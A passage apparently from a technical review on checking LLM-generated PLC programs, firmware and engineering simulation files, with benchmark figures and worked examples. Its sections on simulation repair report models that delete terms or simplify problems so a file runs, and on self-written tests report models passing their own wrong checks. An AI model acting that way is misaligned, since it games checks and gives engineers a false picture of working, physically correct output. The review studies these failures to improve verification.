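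In the few Agents4PLC tasks where the model checker reached a verdict, it was a poor guide to whether the program succeeded. Eleven programs satisfied all their generated properties, and they succeeded in 37 of 40 cases (92.5%). Another 14 programs still violated a property when the system ran out of repair attempts, yet they succeeded in 49 of 53 cases (92.5%). The two groups had different tasks, so the match could be a coincidence, but the second group shows that the generated properties often rejected programs that worked. MATIEC, the compiler used in both Agents4PLC and LLM4PLC, also wrongly rejected 31 of the 100 reference programs because of how they wrote type conversions or mixed number types.

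False acceptances were also common. Of AutoPLC's 100 programs, 94 compiled with a manufacturer's compiler, but these failed the task or broke a safety rule in 179 of 452 cases (39.6%). SemaPLC's compile and runtime checks accepted 89 programs, yet those programs failed the task in 172 of 414 cases (41.5%).

### When code and properties share a misreading

One of the 11 programs that satisfied their properties could never finish its task, which was to release a workpiece onto a receiver, a support that was ready to take it. The input X22 becomes true when the receiver has the workpiece. GPT-5.5 wrote a program that treats X22 as a signal that the receiver is ready, and opens the gripper only when X22 is true. X22 cannot become true until the gripper opens, so the program waits forever. In PLCWorld the gripper stayed closed for all 1,600 scans in each of the task's three cases. Those three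 failures would be the only ones among the 11 programs.

GPT-5.5 had also written the properties. One made X22 a condition for opening the gripper, and another required X22 to be true whenever the program gave the command to open. The program satisfied both because the properties contained the same misreading as the program.

A second reason the model checker could not expose the mistake is that it had no model of the plant, so it let X22 become true at any moment. Even a sensible extra property, such as "the program can reach a state in which it opens the gripper", would have held, because the search includes runs in which X22 is true while the gripper is still closed, which cannot happen in the plant. An engineer could have caught the error by rereading the description of X22, or by adding a rule to the model that X22 stays false until the gripper opens.

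In Kim and colleagues' version of Liu and colleagues' system, the model writes the properties without seeing the code. Models write less effective tests when they see faulty code first, as Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) found for Python in *On the risk of coding before testing*. They had five models write solutions to problems from three standard collections and kept one faulty solution per problem, preferring faults that few of the existing tests revealed. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written without any code. Asking the model to reason step by step made no apparent difference. Writing the tests first clearly helps, but those tests still missed three quarters of the faults, which were difficult to detect.

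When models write their own tests, the expected outputs may be a bigger problem than the choice of inputs. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), models' solutions passed up to 40% more often on tests for which the models had written both the inputs and the expected outputs than on the real tests. When the models only generated random inputs and correct programs supplied the expected outputs, the difference was at most 5%. Some solutions passed all of a model's own tests for a problem but failed the real tests completely.

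### Comparing outputs after every scan

A generated program can be tested without a simulated plant by comparing its outputs with those of a program already known to be correct. CycleBench, also from October 2026, does this for 301 tasks. Chen and colleagues collected existing Structured Text programs as references, and two PLC engineers reviewed each one together with its task description. CycleBench runs the reference and the generated program on the same fixed sequence of inputs and compares every output after every scan, over 61,424 scans in total. The generated program fails if any output differs.

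The shift register described earlier shows why it compares every scan. With the four bits numbered Q0 to Q3 and the new bit called D0, the reference program starts at the far end:

```
Q3 := Q2;
Q2 := Q1;
Q1 := Q0;
Q0 := D0;
```

GPT-4o wrote the same steps in the opposite order:

```
Q0 := D0;
Q1 := Q0;
Q2 := Q1;
Q3 := Q2;
```

When D0 is 0 and the row holds 1111, the reference program copies the old 1s along before inserting the 0, while GPT-4o's program copies the new 0 all the way to Q3.

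| Scan | Command | Reference | GPT-4o's program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | set all bits | 1111 | 1111 |
| 12 | shift in a 0 | 0111 | 0000 |
| 13 | hold | 0111 | 0000 |
| 14 | reset | 0000 | 0000 |

A comparison at scans 2, 7 and 12 happens to find the error, but one at scans 5, 10 and 15 misses it, and so does a final check.

Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens. They took 157 programs from five models that had run to the end but given a wrong output somewhere, and repeated the comparison at fewer scans:

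| Scans compared | Failures missed, of 157 |
|---|---|
| Every scan | 0 |
| Every second scan | 11 |
| Every fifth scan | 34 |
| Every tenth scan | 47 |
| Final scan only | 98 |

The intermediate rows also include each run's first and last scan. When every fifth scan was checked, the number missed ranged from 19 to 44, depending on which scan the count started from. Comparing only final outputs would have raised the models' apparent pass rate from 79.53% to 86.05%.

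Not all of these failures would matter in a factory. In one program, a light controlled by a motion sensor came on one scan late because the program called its timer before passing it the new sensor reading. Nobody would notice that delay in a light, but a similar one in an interlock could be dangerous. Three of the 157 failures were only differences in rounding or at a numerical boundary. PLCWorld would ignore such differences unless they affected the task or broke a rule. CycleBench's inputs also do not react to the program, so it tests for a slow gripper only if somebody has written a sequence that includes one.

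Chen and colleagues tested eight models, each writing programs directly and through adapted versions of Agents4PLC, LLM4PLC and AutoPLC. Of the 9,632 results, 83.99% compiled and 72.07% passed, so about one in seven programs that compiled failed. The adapted systems kept their compiler feedback but not their model checkers. Compared with direct generation, the adapted LLM4PLC raised the share of programs that compiled from 84.93% to 90.53%, but the share that passed barely changed, from 74.63% to 74.42%. With direct generation, 87% of programs passed when the reference program had at most 20 lines, but only 49% passed when it had more than 80.

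Chen and colleagues also ran SemaPLC with GPT-4o on the 301 tasks. Their results give an estimate of how often its gate is wrong, which Tu and colleagues did not report. The gate accepted 75 programs, of which 6 (8%) failed the comparison. SemaPLC had written 138 correct programs, but the gate accepted only 69 of them. It rejected 42, and the other 27 had no complete and up-to-date check result. In PLCWorld, programs that had passed SemaPLC's checks failed in 41.5% of cases. The two failure rates are not directly comparable because the model and the tasks were different. Most CycleBench tasks are small blocks that run for about 15 scans and do not have to move anything.

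### Choosing among several programs

Chen and colleagues' own system, CycleGen, checks programs without a reference program by using a compiler and tests that the model writes. The model first writes up to six test cases from the task description, each with inputs and expected outputs for up to ten scans. It then writes five programs in a separate conversation, without seeing the tests. Each program that does not compile gets one repair attempt. CycleGen runs the tests on all the programs that compile and chooses the one that passes the most cases. It breaks ties by choosing the program with the fewest wrong outputs, then the earliest.

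Chen and colleagues measured what each part contributed, averaged over the eight models. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the share of compiled programs that were wrong:

| Method | Compiled | Passed | Tokens per task | Wrong among compiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One program | 84.93% | 74.63% | 1,929 | 12.1% |
| Five programs, first that compiles | 92.23% | 79.94% | 9,740 | 13.3% |
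| Same, with repair | 94.85% | 81.69% | 11,922 | 13.9% |
| Same, with self-written tests but no repair | 92.23% | 81.02% | 16,015 | 12.2% |
| CycleGen (repair and tests) | 94.89% | 83.31% | 18,197 | 12.2% |

More than half of the gain came from writing five programs and taking the first that compiled. Like any retry, this let through more wrong programs as well as more correct ones, and the share of compiled programs that were wrong rose. Repair raised that share a little further, and the self-written tests brought it back to about where it started. Compared with taking the first program that compiled after repair, using the tests replaced a wrong program with a correct one 49 times and a correct program with a wrong one 10 times.

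Increasing the number of programs from five to eight brought no further gain. CycleGen used 38.8% more tokens, and four fewer of the 2,408 results passed. With five programs, there was often no better one to choose, since in 327 cases none was known to behave correctly. In another 75 cases, at least one program had correct outputs but CycleGen returned a different one. In 21 of those 75, the self-written tests gave a wrong program a higher score than a correct one.

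In a smaller trial on 24 tasks, Chen and colleagues ran the tests on the reference programs, which should pass every case. The reference programs did so in only 75 of 138 sets of tests. The other 63 sets would have rejected a correct program if a perfect score were required. These errors do limited harm in CycleGen, which uses the tests to rank programs and returns one even if it fails some of them. When the researchers planted small faults in the reference programs, the sets that the originals had fully passed caught the fault 73% of the time. Chen and colleagues developed CycleGen on the same 301 tasks, so its advantage may shrink on new ones.

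### Agents that decide when their firmware is ready

CycleGen follows a fixed procedure, whereas an agent can decide what to test and when to stop. García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, studied such agents on firmware development. Firmware is the software that runs on a device's built-in chip. They simulated the chip (an ESP32, a common microcontroller) and five small plants, and gave agents a plain-language description of each task.

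The easiest task is to keep a tank filled. The pump must start when the level falls below 30 and stop when it rises above 80. Between those levels, the pump must stay on or off as it was, and it must stop if the sensor sends nothing for a second. An agent that tests only levels of 20 and 90 might see both tests pass and submit its program, even if the program wrongly stops the pump at 50. In another task, a chamber keeps warming after its heater switches off. The temperature must never exceed 56 °C, but a program with the right switching thresholds can still overshoot. A test with the simulated chamber would show this overshoot, which a test of the program's outputs alone would miss.

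Seven models attempted each task three times at each of four levels of feedback, for a total of 420 runs. At the first level, they had one submission and no testing tools. At the second, they could write tests and run the firmware before their single submission. At the third and fourth, they could submit repeatedly. The third level reported whether a submission had passed, and the fourth reported exactly what had failed. Hidden tests determined the result of every run.

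| Model | One submission, no tools | Own tests | Pass or fail | Full error messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 13 | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10 | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 8 | 9 | 9 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 4 | 4 | 8 | 10 |
| All seven models | 37 | 39 | 48 | 56 |

The figures for individual models are out of 15 and the totals out of 105. Letting the agents test their own work added two passes overall, while giving them feedback from the hidden tests added many more. García-Carrasco and colleagues conclude that the weaker models can often repair a fault once they are told about it, but have trouble finding it themselves. With 15 runs per figure, only differences of nearly half the runs are statistically reliable, so the small gaps between models are weak evidence that one is better than another. The simulated plants behaved the same way every time, and text messages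 replaced electrical signals, so the agents never had to deal with noisy sensors or wiring.

Part of the gain from hidden feedback may also be overfitting, as in the software repair loops described earlier, because the same tests guided the repairs and determined the result.

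## Engineering simulations that finish with the wrong physics

If an agent sets up the wrong problem for a flow or heat calculation, the solver can still return a smooth, plausible result, so the engineer who asked for it gets no sign of the mistake. A simulated plant, by contrast, exposes a faulty control program because the part never reaches its destination.

### What the agent writes

Computational fluid dynamics (CFD) divides space into small cells, which together form a *mesh*, and calculates quantities such as velocity and pressure in each cell. OpenFOAM is a widely used open-source program for this work. An agent that uses it does not write the solver itself, only a folder of text files that tell the solver what to do. Somasekharan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *CFDLLMBench*, put a typical case at six or seven files and 300 to 600 lines. The files set:

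- the mesh and the shape of the region
- the equations, through the choice of solver, turbulence model and fluid properties
- the starting values and the boundary conditions, which determine what happens at inlets, outlets and walls
- the numerical settings, such as the time step and the end time

Some mistakes stop the run. For example, a poor combination of settings can make the computed values grow without limit until the solver crashes, and an agent can then use the log to try to correct the files. *IteraSim RAG* (Kumar, 2026) describes a system in which one agent plans the case, another writes the files, and a third runs them, reads the log and patches the files for up to ten rounds. In Kumar's test, this loop repaired both deliberately corrupted cases, and all six reference configurations ran to completion.

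The fact that a simulation finished is weak evidence that its physics is right. A solver adjusts its values until the *residuals*, the amounts by which those values fail to satisfy the equations in the input files, are small. Small residuals therefore mean that the solver has solved the problem in the files, which may not be the problem the engineer asked for.

### A wall that loses too much heat

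*Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to simulate a body whose right side loses heat to surroundings that are at 20 degrees. The language model instead held the right side itself at 20 degrees.

Some invented dimensions show how much this matters. Take a wall 0.1 m thick with a conductivity of 3 W/(m·K) and its left face at 100 °C. The right face loses heat to air at 20 °C, at a rate of 2 W/m² for every degree of difference. Once temperatures are steady, the heat flowing through the wall equals the heat passing into the air. If T is the temperature of the right face, then:

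```
(3 / 0.1) × (100 − T) = 2 × (T − 20)
```

This gives T = 95 °C and a heat loss of 150 W/m². If the right face is instead held at 20 °C, the calculated heat loss is 30 × 80 = 2,400 W/m², 16 times the correct value. In both versions, the temperature falls linearly across the wall and the solver finishes immediately with tiny residuals. In Song and colleagues' test, the mistake produced an error of about 80 degrees near the boundary.

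### Recovering the equations from the input file

Song and colleagues check for such mistakes without running the simulation. They work with input files for MOOSE, an open-source program for simulating problems that combine several kinds of physics, such as heat and mechanical stress. Each file lists named objects, most of which add one known term to the equations, so a checking program can reconstruct the equations from the list.

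MOOSE works with what mathematicians call the weak form of an equation. To obtain it for the wall, multiply the heat equation by a test function ψ that is zero on the left face, where the temperature is known, then integrate over the wall by parts. With conductivity k and heat-loss rate h, the result must hold for every such ψ:

```
∫ k ∇ψ·∇T dV  +  ∫ ψ h (T − 20) dS  =  0
   whole wall        right face
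```

The `HeatConduction` object supplies the first integral and the `ConvectiveHeatFluxBC` object supplies the second. In the faulty file, a `DirichletBC` object replaces `ConvectiveHeatFluxBC` and fixes T at 20.

The checking program looks up each object in a table and lists the terms, boundary conditions, starting values, coefficients and time scheme (steady or changing). It then compares this list with a reference list and calculates an Intent Fidelity Score (IFS):

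IFS = 1 − (total weight of failed items) / (total weight of all items)

The weights are 4 for a missing time derivative, 3 for a wrong main term, 2 for the wrong type of boundary condition, and 1 for a wrong value. A shortened list for the wall might contain the heat conduction term (3), two boundary conditions (2 each) and the conductivity (1). The faulty file fails one boundary condition and scores 1 − 2/8 = 0.75, below the 0.85 that Song and colleagues require.

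A file with the correct boundary condition but a conductivity of 0.3 instead of 3 would score 0.875 and pass, although it would put the right face at 68 °C instead of 95 °C. The score is known to be weak at catching such errors. Of 766 imperfect files that four models wrote without feedback, 12.5% had errors only in coefficients or material properties, and these files scored 0.94 on average. Song and colleagues therefore added a separate check of those values. Among 176 files with comparable values, this check flagged 32 with a high IFS but many wrong numbers.

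The reference list can be wrong too. For the benchmark, experts wrote a correct input file for each case, and the checking program derived the list from that file. A user with a new problem has no such file, so the language model extracts the list from the request. If the model interprets "cooled by air at 20 °C" as a fixed temperature, the list and the input file contain the same mistake and the check passes, much as GPT-5.5's factory program satisfied properties that contained the model's own mistake.

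### What execution-only repair leaves behind

Song and colleagues' benchmark has 220 cases, nearly half of them on heat conduction and the rest on subjects such as elasticity and flow through porous rock. Each request gives every boundary condition and material value in plain language. When Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash answered directly, 56% to 66% of their files had boundary condition errors, and 25% to 40% had a missing or extra term.

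The researchers then compared two kinds of feedback. One came from trying to run the file, and the other was a list of mismatches between the reconstructed equations and the list extracted from the request. In both versions, the same fixed code filled in missing parameters and default settings. The first three columns of figures are shares of all 220 cases, while the last is calculated from them:

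| Model and feedback | Ran | Ran, IFS at least 0.85 | Ran, IFS below 0.85 | Low IFS among those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, execution | 83.2% | 43.2% | 40.0% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, equations | 91.4% | 60.0% | 31.4% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4, execution | 82.3% | 42.3% | 40.0% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4, equations | 86.8% | 56.8% | 30.0% | 35% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, execution | 74.1% | 35.0% | 39.1% | 53% |
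| DeepSeek V4 Flash, equations | 87.7% | 60.0% | 27.7% | 32% |

Access to the official MOOSE documentation hardly changed this. With documentation and execution-only repair, DeepSeek V4 Flash produced files that ran with the wrong physics in 84 of 220 cases (38.2%). Only 163 files ran, so more than half of the running files were wrong. Equation feedback with the same documentation reduced the share of all cases to 28.6%.

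A file counted as "ran" if MOOSE exited normally, if it began solving before the first error, or if no error appeared within two seconds, so some of these runs may have crashed later.

Execution feedback can make the physics worse because deleting the faulty part of a file is an easy way to stop an error. In one elasticity case, the file referred to an undefined material property. The model removed the stress terms that used the property, and the IFS fell from 0.61 to zero. In a separate trial, Song and colleagues asked DeepSeek to write a minimal runnable version when the full problem was difficult. The number of files that ran rose from 4 to 16 out of 20. One of these was supposed to simulate carbon spreading through a hot two-dimensional steel part but simulated only the temperature along a line.

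The comparison probably overstates the benefit of equation feedback somewhat. The model that received it also started from a structured list of the physics, while the published prompt for execution-only repair is just an instruction to review the file and fix any problems. The same scoring program supplied the feedback and graded the result, though with different reference lists. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, equation feedback led to a higher score than execution feedback on equation terms (0.924 against 0.742) but a lower one on coefficients (0.633 against 0.745). Some of the drop in the coefficient score may be an artefact, since the checking program could not always read a value that the file stored under a name.

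Song and colleagues also applied the method to four other simulation tools in small trials. OpenFOAM would need a different approach, because its input files do not list the terms of the weak form.

### Comparing the computed result with a reference

Somasekharan and colleagues judge OpenFOAM cases by their results. They compare the computed field ŷ with a reference solution y at the final time, using the normalised mean squared error (NMSE):

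NMSE = Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σy² × 100%

CFDLLMBench has two sets of simulation tasks, and in both it counts a result as accurate if the normalized mean squared error (NMSE) is 10% or less. In CFDCodeBench, the model writes Python programs for 24 flow and heat problems. A program succeeds only if it runs, is accurate and is *convergent*, meaning that its error shrinks when the mesh and time step become finer. In FoamBench, the model writes complete OpenFOAM cases, 110 of them variations on tutorials and 16 new ones designed by experts. These have to run and be accurate, but they are not tested for convergence.

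The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Haiku 3.5, GPT-4o, o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma-2-9B-IT. Newer models have since replaced all six. On 90 multiple-choice questions about CFD, o3-mini answered 92% correctly. On CFDCodeBench, most of the commercial models wrote programs that ran in over 60% of cases, but the best success rate was about 14%. The best results on FoamBench came from Claude Sonnet 3.5 in Foam-Agent, a system that retrieves similar cases and uses a reviewer to repair failed runs. It succeeded on 34% of the tutorial variations and 25% of the new cases.

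The reviewer's effect on the 110 tutorial variations resembles what Song and colleagues found. These counts are calculated from the published rates:

| Foam-Agent with Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Ran | Ran and accurate | Wrong among those that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reviewer | 41 | 22 | 46% |
| With the reviewer | 92 | 37 | 60% |

With the reviewer, 51 more cases ran, but only 15 more were accurate. An engineer who accepted every simulation that ran would have accepted 36 more inaccurate ones.

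Even cases that count as accurate may contain sizeable errors. A field that is 30% too high everywhere has an NMSE of 9% and passes. The NMSE can also depend on the units. For the wall with the wrong boundary condition, it is about 20% in degrees Celsius but only 1.4% in kelvin, because the same error is small compared with temperatures of around 370 K. The wall would pass in kelvin even though its heat loss is sixteen times too high. Checking the heat loss, which is the quantity the engineer needs, would catch the mistake.

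### Has the flow finished developing?

Where no reference solution exists, *CFD Forge* (Oza, Johnson and Barati Farimani, 2026) tests whether a simulation is complete and internally consistent. Its language model (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) interprets the request, reads the evidence from each run and proposes the next step from a fixed list. Ordinary code then applies numerical checks written for that type of flow and decides whether to accept the result.

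For a nozzle that accelerates gas past the speed of sound, there are twenty checks. In one run the simulation stopped after 1 millisecond of simulated time and failed three of them. The model proposed continuing, the code approved, and the run passed at 6 milliseconds:

| Check | Limit | At 1 ms | At 6 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between mass flowing in and out | 0.1% | 1.35% | 0.06% |
| Drift in monitored values | 0.2% | 2.0% | 0.08% |
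| Change in the whole field | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.13% |

At 1 millisecond, exit conditions were already within 0.7% of the values predicted by a standard simplified theory. In a completed run of the same nozzle, they differed from those values by up to 1.83%. The unfinished run would therefore have passed a check that compared only exit conditions with theory, and by a wider margin than the finished run.

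Equal flow in and out is the wrong test when the flow is meant to keep changing. In a channel with a step on its floor, Oza and colleagues simulated a shock wave moving upstream. At the end of the run, 16% less gas was leaving than entering, because gas was accumulating behind the shock. Their check therefore includes the stored mass. With M for the mass in the channel at step n, Δt for the time step and Φ for the net outflow, the quantity

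r = (M[n] − M[n−1]) / Δt + Φ[n]

should be close to zero. Relative to the larger of the two flows, it never exceeded 6 × 10⁻¹¹, against a limit of 10⁻⁶. The solver's method conserves mass by construction, so this check can find a missing boundary flow or a spurious source but says nothing about whether the mesh is fine enough.

Turbulent flow around a cube needed another kind of check. The solver finished normally and the average drag drifted by only 0.075%, which suggested a settled flow. But the sideways force was still oscillating with growing strength. Its average size in the second half of the final period was 2.1 times that in the first half, above the limit of 1.25, so the check rejected the run. Oza and colleagues set this limit after they had the data, and they ran the cube outside the agent system. Any limit below 2.1 would also have rejected the run, but the case does not show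 that they would have thought of the check in advance.

### Is the mesh fine enough?

*Discretisation error* comes from dividing space and time into finite steps. The usual test is to repeat the simulation on a finer mesh and see how much the answer changes. CFD Forge does less to check for this error than it does for unfinished flows. Before the agent sessions, Oza and colleagues ran the nozzle on four meshes, from 2,112 to 13,200 cells. Between the two finest, no reported quantity changed by more than 0.41%, within their 0.5% limit. The agent's accepted nozzle runs all used the coarsest mesh and relied on that earlier study.

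In one session, an engineer asked whether the answer for the channel with a step depended on the mesh. The model proposed a finer mesh, and the code approved an increase from 4,032 to 16,128 cells. Both runs passed their checks, so the model proposed accepting the result. The code rejected this because nobody had set a limit for how much the two answers could differ, and the session ended as inconclusive. This was the right outcome, but the engineer still had no answer.

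### What happens when the model decides

Oza and colleagues also tested whether the language model could replace the checks. They took the record of an accepted run and planted 18 faults in copies of it, such as a note that the solver had not completed. For 13 of the faults, the altered entry was in the evidence the model received. Without the check results, the model accepted 12 of those 13 in all three attempts, usually on the grounds that the run had reached its target time. When the model received the check results and the code made the decision, the system accepted none of the faulty runs.

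The prompts also differed, so the check results may not explain the whole improvement. Letting the code overrule the model did not change which faulty runs the system accepted, because the model never proposed accepting a run when it could see a failed check. A simple rule with no language model reached the same verdicts, though the system still needed the model to interpret requests and set up cases.

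The checks can also be faulty. In one session, the code rejected a run because it found the words for a fatal numerical error in the solver's log, but they came from a start-up message about monitoring for such errors. The model accepted the false alarm and proposed stopping. After Oza and colleagues corrected the check, the same run passed. All 19 agent sessions took place during the system's development and covered only the nozzle and the step, so there is no estimate of how often the checks would be wrong on new requests.

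### Factory models that run but give wrong answers

A factory simulation can be wrong in the same way, even though it has no flow equations. *Discrete-event simulation* jumps from one event to the next, such as a machine finishing a part, and estimates quantities like output per hour. *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design* tests agents on 18 simulation tasks of this kind, from a single machine to published production lines. The agents used SimuLean, a simulator in which they add and connect ready-made machines, buffers and vehicles through commands.

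The researchers fixed the tasks, reference models and success criteria before the main runs, and did not use four of the tasks while designing the agents' commands. Each agent attempted every task three times, in a fresh session and without human help. Separate software then ran the agent's model and the reference model 100 times each, without relying on the agent's own report. For every required quantity, the software calculated a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the two models. The whole interval had to lie within ±5% for output and machine use, and within ±15% for waiting times and numbers of parts, so a model with an interval of 2% to 6% for output would fail.

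Claude Opus 5.5 built a valid model in 93 of 108 attempts (86%) across both versions of the commands. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did so in 43 of 54 attempts (80%) with the later version.

SimuLean's own gate builds each model and runs it briefly, and the run must end without an error or a deadlock. On nine of the tasks, Opus produced 24 valid models in 27 attempts with this gate and 23 without it. The gate may have made no difference, because it could not detect the remaining errors. The researchers describe all the remaining failures as silent, meaning the model ran but gave wrong answers, although two of Opus's 15 failures came from reaching the token limit. If the other 13 all passed the gate, about 12% of the models that passed were wrong.

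People make silent errors too. One of the researchers built two of the benchmark models by hand and, in each, entered an average processing time in the rate field. The simulation still builds and runs, but a machine that should take 3.3 minutes per part finishes 3.3 parts per minute, about eleven times too fast.

A reference model can also contain such an error. The researchers asked Opus to rebuild a model of a robotic welding workshop from a published study, both in SimuLean and as Python code. Comparing the agent's models with the published one revealed an error in the published model, which experts had built. After the researchers corrected the error, the agent's models agreed with the published one to within 1%. If they had assumed the published model was correct, their test would have rejected the agent's correct models.

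## Dividing the work between model and fixed code in carbon-storage simulation

Much of the work of setting up a simulation, such as converting units or calculating water pressure at a given depth, follows rules that an engineer can write down once. If ordinary code does that work, the language model has fewer chances to make mistakes. *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes a system built this way at Stanford University for simulations of carbon dioxide storage.

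Storage operators inject carbon dioxide into porous rock beneath a layer that should seal it in. Simulations predict where the gas goes, how far the pressure rises and whether the rock deforms. The Stanford system uses GEOS, an open-source simulator of underground flow and rock mechanics. GEOS reads each problem from XML files, which are text files made up of named elements with settings called attributes. The version the team used has about 275 types of element and nearly 3,000 attributes. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which a geoscientist new to GEOS needed about three hours to write the two files for a simple problem.

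This invented fragment injects 2 kg of CO₂ per second for 1,460 days, in a simulation that lasts 3,650 days:

```
<SourceFlux name="injection" objectPath="ElementRegions"
            setNames="{ injector }" component="0" scale="-2.0"
            beginTime="0" endTime="126144000"/>

<Events maxTime="315360000">
  <PeriodicEvent name="solve" maxEventDt="864000" target="/Solvers/flow"/>
  <PeriodicEvent name="save" timeFrequency="31536000" target="/Outputs/fields"/>
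</Events>
```

Times are in seconds, and the minus sign means fluid enters the rock. According to GEOS's *Event Management* page, the simulator repeatedly goes through the list of events and triggers each one when its conditions are met. The `solve` event advances the calculation. The names must also match other parts of the file. Ho and colleagues point out that if the name of the injection region is misspelled, GEOS reads the file without an error and runs with no injection.

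### What the model writes and what the code builds

The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, extracts the geometry, fluids, well settings and duration from the request. It also writes any part of the input file that no rule covers and proposes repairs when a run fails. Fixed code sizes the mesh, converts units, matches names across the file, and builds standard components such as wells and timed injection sources. It also calculates the initial state, starts GEOS, and checks the inputs, the edits and the results.

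The initial pressure is a good example of work that suits fixed code. Before injection, the brine in the rock should be at rest, so the pressure at depth d has to support the weight of the brine above it:

p(d) = p₀ + ∫₀ᵈ ρ g dz

Here p₀ is the pressure at the top, ρ is the density of the brine and g is gravitational acceleration. At a depth of 3,000 m, the pressure is about 29.5 MPa if the density is 1,000 kg/m³ and 31.0 MPa if it is 1,050 kg/m³. A production well held at 30 MPa would draw fluid out of the rock only in the denser case. The code therefore takes the density from the fluid model selected for the simulation rather than having the language model estimate it.

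When a request leaves something unspecified, the code applies a preset default and records it. If it detects the ambiguity but has no default, it stops and requests clarification. The code cannot record which values the language model filled in, because the XML file does not show where a value came from.

Simulators also have defaults, which are even harder to notice. In *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (Lie, Møyner and colleagues, 2026), an agent using GPT-5.2 built a model of water displacing oil in a reservoir and wrote a technical report on it. Another agent then rebuilt the model from the report. The first agent's code relied on the simulator's default for fluid compressibility, so the agent never chose a value and the report did not mention one. The second agent assumed that the fluids were incompressible. Both models ran, but in the rebuilt one the water sank quickly and spread along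 the bottom of the reservoir, while in the original the two fluids stayed much more mixed.

Agents also rarely ask about missing information. Ho and colleagues gave an agent incomplete requests and a tool for questioning a supervisor, played by another language model. The agent used the tool in only 2 of 64 trials and usually copied values from similar example files instead.

### One injection request through five checks

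While developing their system, Taverniers and colleagues requested the schedule in the fragment above: 2 kg/s for 1,460 days, then no injection until day 3,650. The generated files instead injected 10 or 5 kg/s and did not stop. The system now applies five checks, and a file that injects 10 kg/s throughout would fare as follows:

| Check | What it tests | File with 10 kg/s |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | The file contains only elements and attributes that GEOS accepts | Passes |
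| Physical admissibility | The values are possible and compatible with each other | Passes, if the rock can take that rate |
| Input fidelity | The file matches the request | Fails: wrong rate and no stopping time |
| Physics after the run | The results obey physical laws, such as conservation of mass | Passes: the stored mass matches the mass injected |
| Output fidelity | The results match the request | Fails: far too much CO₂ |

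The system would reject this file before running it, but the early files ran and passed the mass check. At 10 kg/s for the full 3,650 days, the simulation stores about 3.15 billion kg of CO₂, 12.5 times the 252 million kg requested. The output check requires the stored mass to be within 1% of the requested amount on day 1,460 and to change by no more than 1% of the requested amount after that.

Checking the output as well as the input can catch errors that don't show up in the rate or the dates. For example, if the name of the injection region is misspelled, the input file still has the correct rate, but the simulation stores no CO₂.

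The system accepts a result only if every applicable check passes without warnings or missing data. After the team added a rule that builds the injection source, five new runs passed all the checks, with stored masses within one part in a million of the requested amounts, which shows that the rule corrects the error it was written for. The median time from request to result was less than two and a half minutes.

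Lie and colleagues rely more heavily on the simulator. Their agent stops when the run has finished and no known ambiguity remains. They treat a finished run as evidence that the solution satisfies the equations, because their simulator finishes only if it has conserved mass and its solver has converged. The run at 10 kg/s could meet that standard, and Lie and colleagues acknowledge that a finished run may not be the one the user wanted.

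### Eighty attempts at two problems

Taverniers and colleagues measured how much each part of their system contributes, using two problems, each covering one year. In one, a plume of CO₂ already in the rock rises through it. In the other, an injection well and a production well drive CO₂ through rock filled with brine. Each of four versions of the system attempted each problem ten times, with repair switched off.

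The simplest version gave the model only the request. The second added documentation, example files and written instructions. The third added *normalisation*, in which code corrects inconsistent names, units and mesh regions and adds missing supporting parts. The complete version added *synthesis*, in which code calculates the initial state and well pressures and builds the components that depend on them.

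| Version | Structurally valid files | Accepted simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 5/20 | 0/20 |
| Documentation and examples added | 20/20 | 0/20 |
| Normalisation added | 20/20 | 0/20 |
| Synthesis added | 20/20 | 20/20 |

When given documentation and examples, the model wrote valid files every time, but none led to an accepted simulation. Even after normalisation, none of the ten plume files reproduced the requested initial pressure and temperature. In nine of the ten two-well attempts, the well pressures did not have the requested relationship to the pressure in the rock, and the tenth exceeded a pressure limit before the run.

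Synthesis was not enough by itself either. The team ran 20 files written with documentation and examples through synthesis, once with normalisation and once without. All 20 were accepted with normalisation, but only 9 without it. The 11 failures were all ten two-well files, mostly because they lacked a pressure calculation that the well controls needed, and one plume file that defined the same rock component twice.

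The 20 out of 20 result probably overstates how well the system would do on new problems. The team used both problems while developing the rules, so the test shows that the rules work where the developers expected them to. "Accepted" means only that a simulation passed the system's own checks. The same researchers designed the rules and the checks, so both could contain the same mistake. No independent judge examined the accepted simulations, so the false acceptance rate is unknown.

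Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern on a wider range of GEOS problems. They gave Claude Code, running the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a short list of GEOS terms and a schema checker. Over 51 attempts, the number of files whose main fault was a missing section fell from 6 to 3, but the number whose main fault was a wrong value hardly changed, from 12 to 11. These counts are small, and a language model classified the faults. A schema checker can check that a permeability is present and is a number, but not that the number is right for a particular rock.

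### Errors that the physics checks miss

Taverniers and colleagues tested what the physics checks can detect on their own. They switched off the input checks and put seven faults, one at a time, into a valid file for flow and rock deformation. Four faults stopped GEOS at the start. Another set porosity, the share of the rock that is empty space, to 1.8, although it cannot exceed 1. That simulation ran but failed the physics checks. The simulations with the other two faults ran and passed.

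One of these faults was a negative density for the solid rock. The physics checks missed it because they cover only the fluid's density, but the full system would have rejected the file before the run. The other fault gave the sealing layer the permeability of the storage rock. That value is normal for a rock, and the output matched that of the correct file over the simulated period. But the layer was no longer a seal, and sealing is the property a storage study most needs to get right.

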